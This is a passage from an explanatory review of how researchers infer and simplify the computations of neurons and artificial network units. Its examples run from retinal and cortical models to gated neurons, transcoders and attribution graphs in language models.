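The last setting turns the linear unit 3a + 4b into (3a + 4b)/√(a² + b²). This unit gives 5 at both (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 4), because its output depends on the proportions of the two features, not their overall strength. A researcher can fit p, q and r in such a formula as ordinary numbers instead of comparing separate models. But the list leaves out some operations, such as the product ab, which is zero when b is zero. The circuit cannot compute it with positive exponents, because it responds to a alone unless the weight of a is zero.

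### Choosing the test points

A typical study goes through these steps:

1. Choose the features and a scale for each.
2. Measure the unit's response to many combinations of them.
3. Fit the free numbers of every candidate to part of the data.
4. Compare the candidates on the remaining data, and with a flexible model that shows how much a better formula could still gain.
5. Run the same procedure on simulated units whose formula is known, to check that it picks the right one.

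The second step limits what the others can achieve. For example, the minimum, the product and the thresholded sum all give ½ at (1, ½), and they agree at every other point where one of the features is at full strength or absent. If a researcher keeps the eye at full strength and varies only the snout, units that compute these three operations will therefore have the same straight tuning curve, no matter how many amounts of snout the researcher tests.

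At (½, ½) the three units give ½, ¼ and 0, and each pair differs most at this point. When responses are noisy, the number of repeats needed to tell two units apart grows with the inverse square of the difference between their responses. The minimum and the product differ by 0.25 at (½, ½) but by only 0.08 at (0.8, 0.4), so the second point requires about ten times as many repeats.

Measurements with one feature at full strength are still useful if the unit applies an unknown, strictly increasing output function. Whatever that function is, the response at (½, ½) must equal that at (1, ½) if the unit takes the minimum, that at (1, ¼) if it multiplies, and that at (1, 0) if it adds. This test applies the logic of iso-response contours to a few chosen pairs.

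Testing on held-out data does not make up for badly chosen points. In photographs of animals, eyes and snouts mostly appear together or not at all, so most photographs would lie near (1, 1) or (0, 0), where all three units agree. Any of the three formulas could then predict a unit's responses to thousands of new photographs almost perfectly, because the new photographs, like the old ones, would rarely show one feature without the other.

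### Recovering a known formula

McFarland, Cui and Butts (2013), in *Inferring Nonlinear Neuronal Computation Based on Physiologically Plausible Inputs*, built their candidate from what a neuron receives. Other neurons send it spikes, and a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes, so each input should already have passed through something like a threshold. Their *nonlinear input model* predicts the firing rate as

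r = F(Σ wᵢ fᵢ(kᵢ·s)).

Here s is the stimulus, kᵢ is the filter of input i, fᵢ is the nonlinear function applied to that filter's output, and wᵢ is +1 for an excitatory input or −1 for a suppressive one. The output function F(u) = α log(1 + e^(β(u − θ))) is a smooth version of a function that is zero below the threshold θ and rises linearly above it.

Fitting the model means searching for the filters and functions that make the recorded spikes most probable. If spikes follow a Poisson distribution, this is done by maximising the sum of R log r − r over all short time bins, where R is the number of spikes recorded in a bin and r is the mean number the model predicts. Adjusting everything at once is usually infeasible, so the search alternates between improving the filters and improving the functions, holding the other fixed each time.

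One test used a simulated retinal cell that fires when the light gets brighter and also when it gets dimmer. If the cell only added its two inputs, their filters would merge into a single filter and the cell could not respond to both changes. The model recovered the two filters and their threshold functions. A quadratic model predicted the cell's responses only slightly less accurately, but it needed three filters, which were mixtures of the real two. The gap in accuracy grew when the stimulus contained more extreme values, as natural stimuli tend to.

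McFarland and colleagues also simulated a cortical neuron with six thresholded inputs, and the fit recovered all six. Another simulated neuron squared the outputs of four filters and added them. For this one, the model returned each squared filter as a pair of inputs with opposite filters, which is possible because

u² = max(0, u)² + max(0, −u)².

The two descriptions give the same response to every stimulus, so no experiment on the neuron's output could distinguish four squared inputs from eight one-sided ones. The quadratic model found the four filters with fewer free parameters. The researchers also point out that a sum of nonlinear inputs can in principle represent any response function. A good fit is therefore informative only if it needs few inputs.

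For one neuron in the primary visual cortex of a macaque, the best version of the model had six excitatory and six suppressive inputs, and it predicted held-out spikes better than a quadratic model (p = 0.002 over ten splits of the data). For a neuron in the auditory midbrain of a zebra finch, the two models did about equally well. Each result comes from a single neuron chosen to illustrate the method. The fitted filters do not necessarily correspond to anatomical cells, according to *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1*, which uses the same model.

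### Subtraction or division in the retina

*Filter-based models of suppression in retinal ganglion cells* (Shahidi, Rozenblit and colleagues, 2025) compares different ways suppression could act. The researchers recorded from the retinas of axolotls, mice and marmosets while the brightness of the whole field flickered at random, then fitted four models to each of 1,312 cells. One model had a single filter and no separate suppression. The other three added a suppressive signal, which was subtracted from the excitation in one model, divided the excitation in another, and came from the model's own earlier spikes in the third.

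On held-out data, the subtractive model beat the model without suppression in 97 per cent of cells, the divisive model in 96 per cent and the feedback model in 85 per cent. But the subtractive model was the best of the three in 46 per cent of cells, the divisive model in 42 per cent and the feedback model in 12 per cent. For most cells, the subtractive and divisive models scored similarly. Shahidi and colleagues concede that without a clearly best model it is difficult to infer how excitation and suppression interact.

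Division and subtraction can be hard to tell apart because they give nearly the same response when suppression is weak. If excitation is e and suppression is a small number s, then e/(1 + s) is close to e − es. With e = 1 and s = 0.1, division gives 0.91 and subtraction gives 0.9. The difference becomes large only at the extremes. When e is 0, dividing it has no effect, but a change in the amount subtracted can still alter the response if the cell has some baseline drive. In the slow cells of the axolotl, for example, some bursts came while the excitatory signal was flat and the suppression eased, and only the subtractive model predicted them.

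The models' performance differed more on new kinds of stimulus than on random flicker, the only kind used to fit them. For some marmoset cells, the researchers used light that flickered at 4 cycles per second while its contrast rose from 0 to 100 per cent, followed by full-contrast light whose frequency rose from 0 to 15 cycles per second. The divisive model made useful predictions over the widest range of contrasts and frequencies, but the subtractive model was best at the lowest frequencies. Any single percentage of "divisive cells" would therefore depend on the stimulus.

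The percentages also exclude cells that respond to both brightening and dimming. Shahidi and colleagues removed these because none of the four models could describe them.

### Divisive normalisation in the visual cortex

A simple way to combine contrast with another feature is to multiply. A neuron might have one tuning curve for contrast and another for how fast a pattern flickers, and respond with their product. *Contrast-Dependence of Temporal Frequency Tuning in Mouse V1* rejects this for the summed response of the mouse's primary visual cortex and fits divisive normalisation instead. If the drive from a pattern of contrast c and frequency f is cⁿT(f), the summed response is

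P = cⁿT(f)/(σⁿ + cⁿT(f)).

Suppose T is 4 for one frequency and 1 for another, and σⁿ is 1. At low contrast, with cⁿ = 0.1, the responses are 0.29 and 0.09, a ratio of about 3. At high contrast, with cⁿ = 10, they are 0.98 and 0.91, which are almost equal. A product would keep the ratio the same at every contrast. An experimenter who measured frequency tuning at only one contrast could not distinguish the two formulas.

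Such experiments use simple patterns. Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021), in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, fitted the operation to responses to natural images and textures. The data came from 166 V1 neurons in two awake macaques, which saw each image for 60 milliseconds. The model applies 32 learned filters to the image and sets negative outputs to zero. It then divides the output y of each filter l by a weighted sum over all the filters:

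zₗ = yₗ^nₗ / (σₗ^nₗ + Σ pₖₗ yₖ^nₖ).

The weights pₖₗ make up the *normalisation pool*. They set how strongly each filter k suppresses filter l, and the model learns them from the data. The predicted response of a neuron is a weighted sum of the normalised filter outputs, passed through an output function. The weights in this sum cannot be negative, so any suppression has to come from the division.

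The researchers compared five models by the share of explainable variance each predicted for new images. The figure for the first model comes from earlier work on the same data.

| Model | Explainable variance predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| One linear filter and an output function | 16.3 |
| Learned filters without division | 46.6 |
| Division with equal weights for all filters | 48.9 |
| Division with learned weights | 49.6 |
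| Convolutional network with three layers | 52.3 |

Adding the division to the model closes about half of the gap between it and the convolutional network. The other half must come from operations the formula lacks. The network is a practical benchmark, but it still leaves nearly half of the explainable variance unpredicted, so a better model could outperform it.

The gain is only 3 points, but the models differ greatly in cross-orientation inhibition, the suppression by perpendicular gratings mentioned earlier. Burg and colleagues tested for it by showing their models a preferred pattern with a perpendicular one laid over it. In the model with learned division, the second pattern reduced the response of about half of the cells by at least 10 per cent. The model without division showed almost no such effect. An average score over natural images would hardly reveal this difference. It remains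 uncertain how common the inhibition is among the 166 neurons, because the monkeys never saw these combined patterns, and the convolutional network, which predicted the recordings better than the division model, showed the effect in fewer cells.

With the learned weights, filters with similar orientations contribute more to each other's normalisation, which contradicts the textbook description, in which all orientations contribute equally. Filters within 45 degrees of each other contributed 1.5 times as much as filters further apart, and the most similar ones contributed 2.3 times as much as perpendicular ones. This pattern appeared in all ten best fits. Learning the weights improved prediction by 0.7 points over equal weights, a modest but statistically significant gain.

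Human brain scans are also evidence against an unselective normalisation pool. In *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3*, Fang, Bloem and colleagues (2023) found that the standard sequence of linear filters, energy and normalisation failed to account for the relative size of responses to straight gratings and curved contours. In their alternative model, normalisation from the surrounding area depends on orientation. Burg and colleagues studied normalisation inside the receptive field rather than around it, so neither finding confirms the other.

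### From formula to mechanism

A neuron may not perform division even if a divisive model fits its responses. Priebe and Ferster (2008) point out that recordings from inside cortical neurons often do not show the inhibition that explanations based on division require. Inhibitory inputs mostly prefer the same stimuli as the excitatory ones, and stimuli that the neuron does not prefer evoke only weak inhibition. These recordings are more consistent with the weights that Burg and colleagues found than with an equally weighted pool, but they do not show what weakens the response when a perpendicular grating appears.

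Different circuits can also compute the same formula. In *Biophysical Models of Neural Computation*, Knoblich, Bouvrie and Poggio (2007) simulated two sets of circuits with different properties, each circuit containing a few hundred neurons. One set was meant to resemble visual cortex and the other the whisker area of rodent cortex. They obtained both the soft maximum and the weighted sum divided by the input's norm with the two sets.

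A simple formula may even hide complicated steps. *Adaptation in cone photoreceptors contributes to an unexpected insensitivity* describes cells in the primate retina that were shown patches of natural images, each paired with a stimulus that would have the same effect on a linear cell. The cells produced similar numbers of spikes for both, so a linear formula describes their output fairly well. But the excitatory currents they received were clearly less linear, which a researcher who saw only the spikes would have no reason to suspect.

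This matters mainly to someone who wants to intervene, for instance by blocking inhibition or removing an earlier unit, because they need to know which steps produce the response. A formula that holds over the relevant inputs is enough to predict a unit's responses.

### Formulas from area V4 in an image classifier

Researchers have also carried formulas from neurons to artificial units. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, took one that physiologists had developed for V4 and applied it to AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. The formula describes a unit that prefers a certain curvature c at a certain angle φ around the centre of a shape:

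f(c, φ) = exp(−(c − c₀)²/2s²) · exp(−(φ − φ₀)²/2t²).

Each factor is a bell curve, and s and t set the widths, so the unit responds strongly only if the right curvature is in the right place. The researchers showed the network the same 362 white shapes that an earlier study had shown to monkeys, and fitted the formula to the units' responses. One unit in the second convolutional layer preferred a sharp corner pointing to the upper left, and its responses had a correlation of 0.78 with the formula's predictions. The correlation was 0.77 for a unit in a late layer and 0.76 for a well-fitted V4 neuron.

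Two controls show that the formula does not fit every set of responses well. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99 per cent of the correlations were below 0.07, whereas 99 per cent of the original correlations were above it. In a network with random weights, only about 14 per cent of units had correlations above 0.5. But a correlation of 0.78 means that the formula accounts for 61 per cent of the variance. AlexNet's responses contain no noise, so the other 39 per cent comes from something the unit does that the formula leaves out.

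Later work on the V4 neurons suggests one such omission. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2021), in *Learning a model of shape selectivity in V4 cells*, refitted the responses of 109 of these neurons with a model that could combine many parts of a shape and give a part a negative weight. They fitted it to 60 per cent of the shapes and tested it on the rest, where the median correlation was 0.60. This was higher than the correlation for the product of two bell curves, even though that formula had been fitted to all the shapes. According to the new model, V4 neurons combine parts from the whole receptive field, and some parts suppress the response. The older formula could not have shown this with any amount of data, because it has only one preferred part and no suppressive term.

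Both models are limited by their features, because they describe every shape by the curvature of its outline, and the stimuli were plain silhouettes. No formula for curvature will describe a unit that responds to fur, however many exponents the researcher adds. In AlexNet, 13 per cent of units did not respond to any of the shapes. If every candidate model predicts a unit's responses poorly, then either the operations or the features may be wrong. A flexible model fitted to the same features can help to show which. If it also predicts poorly, and there are enough data to fit it, the features are probably wrong.

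Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a normalisation step to the outputs of AlexNet's second convolutional layer. The step, which they learned from the statistics of those outputs, divides a unit's output by activity at neighbouring positions only when the two appear to be statistically dependent, as they would be within a single texture. The study did not test whether the original units already behaved this way, so it is not evidence that they normalise. AlexNet does contain a simpler, fixed normalisation that its designers built in, but a researcher can read that directly from the network's design.

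### Gated neurons in language models

In many current language models the operation is also part of the design, so nobody has to fit it. Their gated neurons read from the *residual stream*, a list of numbers that runs through the whole network and to which each layer adds its results. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the common version as

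activation = Swish(g) · u, where Swish(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g)).

Both g and u are weighted sums of the residual stream after a normalisation step. The neuron multiplies its activation by a third list of weights, the output weights, and adds the result back to the stream. For large positive g, Swish(g) is close to g and the neuron multiplies its two sums. For very negative g it is close to 0. In between it dips slightly below zero, with these consequences:

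| g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −6 | 2 | −0.03 |

The texts that activate a neuron most would include only cases like the first row. They would leave out the second row, where the neuron has an equally strong effect but subtracts its output weights from the stream, and the third, where two negative sums produce a weak positive activation. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which the small negative values of Swish matter, although researchers often treat the function as a plain threshold.

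Because the formula is known, they could study neurons from their weights, without running the model on any text. They asked whether a neuron writes in a direction that it also reads. For example, a neuron might read a direction meaning "the next word is *review*". They call it an enrichment neuron if it writes in the same direction, which strengthens the prediction, and a depletion neuron if it writes in the opposite direction. In the conditional versions of both types, the gate reads something unrelated, such as whether the next word should be a verb. Some other neurons write in the direction that the gate reads, by an amount that depends on u, and others write in a direction that neither sum reads.

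Across 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, enrichment was common in the early and middle layers, while later layers tended more towards depletion. The classes depend on a cut-off, because the researchers count two directions as related if the absolute value of their cosine is above 0.5, which permits an angle of up to 60 degrees. But in a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a value of 0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

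They also found many neurons in which g and u read directions that are nearly at right angles but seem to stand for the same concept. They call this *double checking*, because the neuron becomes strongly active only if both readings agree. Such a neuron multiplies two features, so it has a clear interaction by the earlier tests, but a label that names a single concept may still describe it well. Deciding whether the two directions stand for one concept requires a judgement about meaning that can't be derived from the formula.

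The formula is exact only from the residual stream onwards. In any layer after the first, both sums depend on what the earlier layers computed from the text. To predict how the neuron responds when a word changes, we therefore need a description of those layers as well.

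## Replacing the network behind a unit with a smaller model

Thousands of units may lie between the input and a unit deep in a network, too many for a researcher to follow even when each one is simple. *Model reduction* replaces those units with a much smaller model that predicts the deep unit's responses under stated conditions.

A good reduced model is small and accurate, and its parts correspond to something in the full network. A quadratic approximation or a fitted standard operation can be small and accurate even if its terms match no intermediate step in the network, but such a model cannot predict what happens when part of the network changes. Suppose a network computes the smaller of two features, a and b, as a − max(0, a − b), with one hidden unit for the second term. The model b − max(0, b − a) is just as small and gives the same response to every input. But when a = 0.8 and b =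 0.4, silencing the network's hidden unit raises the response from 0.4 to 0.8. The model's hidden unit is already at zero for this input, so silencing it leaves the response at 0.4.

### Attributing a response to hidden units

In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019) reduced a digital twin of the salamander retina to a smaller model. The twin is a three-layer convolutional network, trained in earlier work to predict the firing of ganglion cells from films of natural scenes. It also reproduces several well-known responses to artificial stimuli it was not trained on. Its input covers 50 × 50 positions over 40 time steps. The first layer applies eight filters at 36 × 36 positions, giving 10,368 units that behave much like the retina's bipolar cells.

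The reduction starts by measuring how much each of these units contributes to a response. The gradient at a single point is a poor measure, because it can be zero for a unit that matters a great deal elsewhere. *Integrated gradients* instead raises the stimulus gradually from blank to full strength and averages the gradient along the way. For a stimulus s with parts sᵢ and a response F(s), the attribution to part i is

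Aᵢ = sᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂sᵢ(αs) dα,

where α is the strength of the stimulus. As α increases, F changes at the rate Σ sᵢ ∂F/∂sᵢ, so the attributions add up to F(s) − F(0). Tanaka and colleagues assume that a blank stimulus gives no response, which makes the sum equal to the response itself.

The thresholded sum max(0, a + b − 1) has a response of 1 at (1, 1). Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope with respect to each feature is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. Each feature therefore gets an attribution of ½, and the two attributions add up to the response.

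The same calculation works for hidden units. Let zⱼ be the summed input of first-layer unit j and wⱼ its filter. Then

F(s) = Σ Gⱼ(s)(wⱼ·s), with Gⱼ(s) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂zⱼ dα.

The *effective weight* Gⱼ(s) is the effect of unit j on the response, averaged along the path. It is positive if the unit excites the ganglion cell and negative if the unit inhibits the cell.

This still leaves 10,368 terms, but symmetries in the stimuli reduce that number. When the whole field flashes, every position receives the same light, so all 1,296 copies of a filter have the same output. Adding up their effective weights leaves one term for each of the eight filters, or channels. A moving bar varies along only one axis, which leaves 8 × 36 = 288 terms. Tanaka and colleagues then keep the channels with the largest attributions and connect them to the ganglion cell with their effective weights. For stimuli without such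 symmetries, they suggest reducing the number of terms with a statistical method, but have not tried this.

### The response to a missing flash

When the whole field flashes at regular intervals, a ganglion cell responds weakly to each flash. If the experimenter omits a flash, the cell fires a larger burst at about the time it would have responded to that flash. For rhythms of 6 to 12 flashes per second, the delay between the last flash and the peak of the burst is proportional to the interval between flashes. The retina must therefore keep a brief trace of the rhythm.

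Two earlier explanations had problems. In the first, bipolar cells oscillate after each flash and adjust the period to the rhythm of the flashes, but direct recordings suggest they do not. The second combined cells that respond to brightening (ON cells) with cells that respond to darkening (OFF cells), and it reproduced the shift in the start of the burst but not the shift in its peak.

Tanaka and colleagues found that three of the eight channels were enough. Channel 3, an OFF channel, accounts for most of the small responses to the flashes. Channels 2 and 6, both ON channels, produce the burst, which is approximately the sum of their two attributions. They differ in timing:

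- **Channel 6** has a filter that peaks late and then falls off quickly. Its output depends only on the last flash, so it makes the same late contribution at every rhythm.
- **Channel 2** has a filter that peaks earlier and has a long tail. Its output also depends on the flashes before the last one, and it is larger when they follow one another closely.

At a fast rhythm, channel 2 adds a large early signal, which makes the sum peak earlier. At a slow rhythm it adds little, so the peak comes later. This gives a new hypothesis, that the response to a missing flash depends on three bipolar pathways, one OFF and two ON, with these time courses. Drug experiments had already suggested that the response requires ON bipolar cells, but nobody had proposed two kinds of ON cell with different timing. Tanaka and colleagues did not test the hypothesis in a retina.

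They chose the smallest set of channels that reproduces the defining features of the response, which are a large burst and a peak that shifts with the rhythm. That is a looser standard than predicting the firing rate at every moment. But they also applied the method to three more responses, and each time they found a mechanism close to one that physiologists had already proposed. For example, ganglion cells fire sooner after a large drop in contrast than after a small one. In the reduced model, channel 3 excites the cell quickly and channel 2 inhibits it after a delay. A larger drop strengthens the delayed inhibition, which cuts off the end of the response and makes it peak earlier.

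However, the effective weights depend on the stimulus. When a moving bar suddenly reverses, ganglion cells near the turning point fire a burst. No fixed weighted sum of channel 3's outputs can produce this burst, because the outputs at different positions cancel. The burst occurs because the effective weights rapidly change sign. Thresholds later in the network cause that change, but the reduced model represents them only through the changing weights, so a researcher has to run the full network again to get the weights for a new stimulus. The reduced model shows which channels matter and when, but leaves out part of the nonlinear step that combines them.

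### Compact models of V4 neurons

Another approach is to train a new, smaller network to imitate the large one. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020), in *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, tried to compress V4 neuron models that contained hundreds of filters. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, went much further, compressing a model with 60 million parameters into models about 5,000 times smaller with comparable accuracy.

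The preprint *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023) describes how to compress a large model into a small one. The large model takes its input from a middle layer of ResNet50 and averages the predictions of many small networks. The researchers trained it on recordings from three macaques, made in 44 sessions with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images per session. They then computed its predictions for 12 million photographs and trained a five-layer network, with 100 filters per layer, to reproduce them. This step, called *distillation*, provides almost unlimited training data. When trained directly on the recordings, the same small network predicted only 11 per cent of the explainable variance. Finally, the researchers removed the filters that contributed least to the distilled network and retrained it, stopping when its performance had dropped by 5 per cent relative to the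 large model.

Each neuron has its own compact model, with a median of 164 filters. On new images, the compact models predicted a median of 55 per cent of the explainable variance, compared with 60 per cent for the large model and 45 per cent for a linear readout from ResNet50. The compact and large models' accuracy was strongly correlated across neurons (0.96), so the compression did not fail for one particular kind of neuron. But the large model left a median of 40 per cent of the explainable variance unpredicted, and the compact models cannot reveal computations that the large model did not learn.

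The researchers also tested the compact models on the animals. Images synthesised to maximise a model's output drove the real neuron about 2.5 times as strongly as random photographs. The best photographs from a collection of 500,000 did almost as well, although the models had predicted a stronger response to the synthesised images. In a more demanding test, the researchers changed the pixels of ordinary photographs by an average of only 4 per cent of their range. Changes meant to raise the response increased it by 84 per cent on average, and changes meant to lower it reduced it by 33 per cent. Countless small changes are possible, so success in both directions is good evidence that the models capture how these neurons respond to images close to natural ones.

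Most compact models have many filters in the first three layers and far fewer in the last two. The early filters are similar from one neuron's model to the next, while the later ones differ. Cowley and colleagues therefore trained a single model in which all the neurons share the first three layers. Ten shared filters per layer were enough to beat the readout from ResNet50, and the gains levelled off at around 50 filters per layer.

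One model responds best to a few small dots, and it is small enough for the researchers to trace why. They removed its filters one at a time and measured whether it still preferred small dots to large ones. No single filter in the third layer was essential, and removing 40 of its 54 filters together had little effect. The researchers then examined six of the filters that mattered. Four respond to the curved corners of a dot, one corner each, and excite the next layer. The other two respond to long edges and inhibit it.

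The network adds the outputs of these six filters at each position of the image and applies a threshold. The four corners of a small dot are so close together that the filters' responses to them overlap. Suppose each response is 1 and the threshold is 2. Where all four overlap, the result is max(0, 4 − 2) = 2. The corners of a large dot are farther apart, so the sum at each corner is only 1 and the result is 0. The long edges of a large dot also cause inhibition, while a very small dot excites the corner filters too weakly. None of the six filters detects dots by itself, so pictures of their preferred stimuli would not have revealed the mechanism.

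This mechanism describes how the compact model works. Distillation copies the large model's responses but not its internal steps, so the corner filters may have no counterpart in the large model or in the brain. Cowley and colleagues treat the circuit as a prediction that experimenters could test by tracing or disturbing the connections of V4 neurons. The 2026 article also reports that models of the primary visual cortex and the inferotemporal cortex can be greatly compressed.

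### Three input features of a simulated cortical neuron

A smaller model can also replace a detailed model of a single biological neuron. In *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) simulated cells in the part of rat cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. The simulations include each cell's branches, the ion channels along them and thousands of synapses, with inputs based on recordings and anatomy. They simulated the effect of moving one of nine whiskers, for seven versions of the cell at 81 places in the tissue.

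They grouped the active synapses by type (excitatory or inhibitory), by distance from the cell body in steps of 50 micrometres, and by time in steps of 1 millisecond. Then they searched for the weights that best predict a spike. The reduced model has the form

P(spike) = N(Σ ± w(distance) · v(time) − penalty),

where the sum runs over active synapses, with a plus for excitatory and a minus for inhibitory ones, and N is an output nonlinearity. The spatial weight w falls to about zero at 500 micrometres. Excitatory inputs count most about 4 milliseconds before the spike and inhibitory inputs about 9 milliseconds before it. The penalty represents the cell's reduced excitability just after it has fired. So the model needs only three features: how many excitatory and inhibitory synapses were recently active, where they lie, and how long ago the cell last fired.

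The reported accuracy of 97 per cent (96.7 before rounding) is the share of single trials in which the model correctly predicts whether the cell fires within 25 milliseconds of the whisker's movement. The model was checked against the detailed simulation, not a living neuron. The best of the seven versions reached this accuracy, while the average was 90.9 per cent and the lowest 85.0. The reduced models also reproduced the spread of response probabilities in recordings from rats, and their average response to each whisker had a correlation of 0.77 with the measured one.

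Bast and colleagues stress that the result covers only the passive movement of single whiskers in anaesthetised rats. In awake animals these cells fire more bursts of spikes, which the reduced model cannot reproduce. The researchers cite other work in which it took a seven-layer convolutional network to imitate one neuron across a wide range of inputs. They deliberately gave up that range to get a formula they could analyse.

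The near-linear formula can predict the cell's responses even though the cell works nonlinearly. The cell's outer branches produced calcium spikes, which are strongly nonlinear, in 18 per cent of the trials the researchers examined, and the reduced model predicted these trials about as well as the others. When the researchers removed the NMDA current, one type of receptor current, from the simulation, the cell responded less often. A model fitted to the altered simulation had differently shaped weights and was even more accurate. The shape of the fitted weights therefore captures part of the cell's nonlinear behaviour. The original reduced model has no separate part for the NMDA current, so it could not have predicted the effect of removing that current.

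### Transcoders and circuit tracing

In a language model, the gated or thresholded neurons of each layer form a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Many of these neurons are polysemantic, perhaps because of superposition. Researchers can replace the block with a *transcoder*, which they train to produce the same output from the same input with only a few units active at a time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a set of activations instead of computing the block's output from its input.

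Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to study language models at the AI company Anthropic. For a residual stream x, a transcoder computes

a = J(Ex) and ŷ = Da.

Each row of the matrix E reads one direction of the stream. J passes a value on if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns 0. D turns the active units into an output. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the true output y, plus a penalty on active units. In the *cross-layer* version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer, a unit reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. This shortens the chains of units that a researcher has to follow.

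Such a model is small only because it leaves out the units that are inactive on a given text. For a language model with 18 layers, the researchers trained transcoders with between 300,000 and 10 million units, but only about a hundred are active at each position of a text. A different text therefore gives a different small model.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP with the largest of these transcoders, the most likely next token matched the original model's for 50 per cent of test texts. They had excluded easy texts, on which the original model was very confident. Errors can build up from layer to layer because each transcoder receives inputs that differ from those it was trained on. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports a match of about 50 per cent for full replacement.

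To study one text, the researchers therefore fix the normalisation divisors and the *attention patterns* at their values in the original model. Attention patterns determine how much information each position takes from every other. The researchers also add a correction for the transcoders' error to each MLP output. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that text. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the match to the local agreement of a Taylor approximation.

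After these corrections, the summed input of a transcoder unit t is exactly a sum of contributions from earlier units, words and error terms:

hₜ = Σ aₛwₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of source s and wₛₜ is the total weight of all direct paths from s to t. The researchers draw these contributions as an *attribution graph* that leads from the text to the predicted word. A full graph can have millions of connections. Pruning usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes at the cost of a fifth of the explained behaviour, which can still leave hundreds of nodes.

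In one example, a text names a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and stops after the "N" of its acronym, and the model continues with "DAG". In the graph, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate units for writing that word's first letter in the right position in the acronym, and these units activate units for writing "DAG".

Such a graph shows one kind of nonlinear combination, the threshold on a sum. If a unit has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.7 from one source and 0.6 from another, the two together activate it, but neither could alone. The connections by themselves look like independent additive effects, so a reader has to compare the contributions with the threshold to find this conjunction.

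The graph does not show other combinations. A gated neuron multiplies two sums, while the transcoder imitates the block with thresholds. A thresholded sum can match a product when each feature is fully present or absent, but not at intermediate amounts. The graph also contains only active units, so if one feature keeps a unit silent by inhibiting it, neither the unit nor the inhibition appears. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moves between words but not why the model moves it. In the acronym example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns.

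The error terms have no inputs in the graph, so any path through one of them is partly unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures the size of this gap with two scores on 100 texts. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that runs from the text to the prediction through transcoder units without passing through an error term. It was 0.62 for the best design and 0.58 for the other two, so even in the best design nearly two fifths of the influence passes through an error term. The *completeness score* is more lenient because it counts the part of each unit's input that comes from known sources. It was about 0.9 for all three designs.

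How much error is acceptable depends on what the replacement is for. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders, without error corrections. The resulting images had qualitatively the same content as the originals but were not exact copies. *DifFRACT* considers this faithful enough for tracing circuits. But two networks can produce similar images through different internal steps, so similar images are not enough to show that a traced circuit is right.

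### Joint effects and competing explanations

Every attribution method that divides a response into shares has trouble with features that act together. For the product ab, integrated gradients gives each feature a share of ab/2. At (1, 1) the shares are ½ and ½, the same as for the average (a + b)/2, although the product requires both features and the average only adds their contributions. The equal split also depends on the convention of increasing both features together. If a rises to 1 before b starts to rise, the product stays at 0 while a rises, and b gets the whole response.

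The next table gives the shares at the input (1, ½) for the five units with the same preferred stimulus, and how much the response drops when an experimenter removes one feature.

| Unit | Response | Share of a | Share of b | Drop without a | Drop without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| ab | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
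| min(a, b) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The minimum is the most awkward case because feature a gets no share of the response, even though removing a abolishes it. This happens because b is smaller than a along the whole path. A reduction that keeps only parts with large attributions would therefore discard a. Measuring how much the response drops when features are removed avoids this problem and also reveals the interaction. Adding the drops from removing each feature separately, then subtracting the drop from removing both, gives the interaction contrast between these feature amounts and zero. This is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 for the average, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the product, and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the maximum.

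The choice of stimuli causes a different problem. If an experiment always shows one feature at full strength, a reduced model can leave that feature out and stay perfectly accurate until the feature changes. Bast and colleagues state this condition, which keeps their claim accurate but doesn't show how far beyond it the model holds. Tanaka and colleagues suggest searching for stimuli on which the reduced and full models disagree most. In a digital twin or an artificial network, an ordinary gradient search can find these stimuli, which show where the reduced model fails.

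Several reduced models may also fit equally well, even with varied stimuli. Suppose two hidden units h₁ and h₂ always have the same value and the output is h₁ + h₂. The models 2h₁ and 2h₂ are each smaller than the network and predict every response correctly. Tanaka and colleagues leave for later work the related question of whether networks trained from different random starts would yield the same reduced model. Bast and colleagues partly answer this for their simulations, in which all seven versions of the cell led to similar weights despite differences in shape and ion channels.

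### Testing a reduced model by intervention

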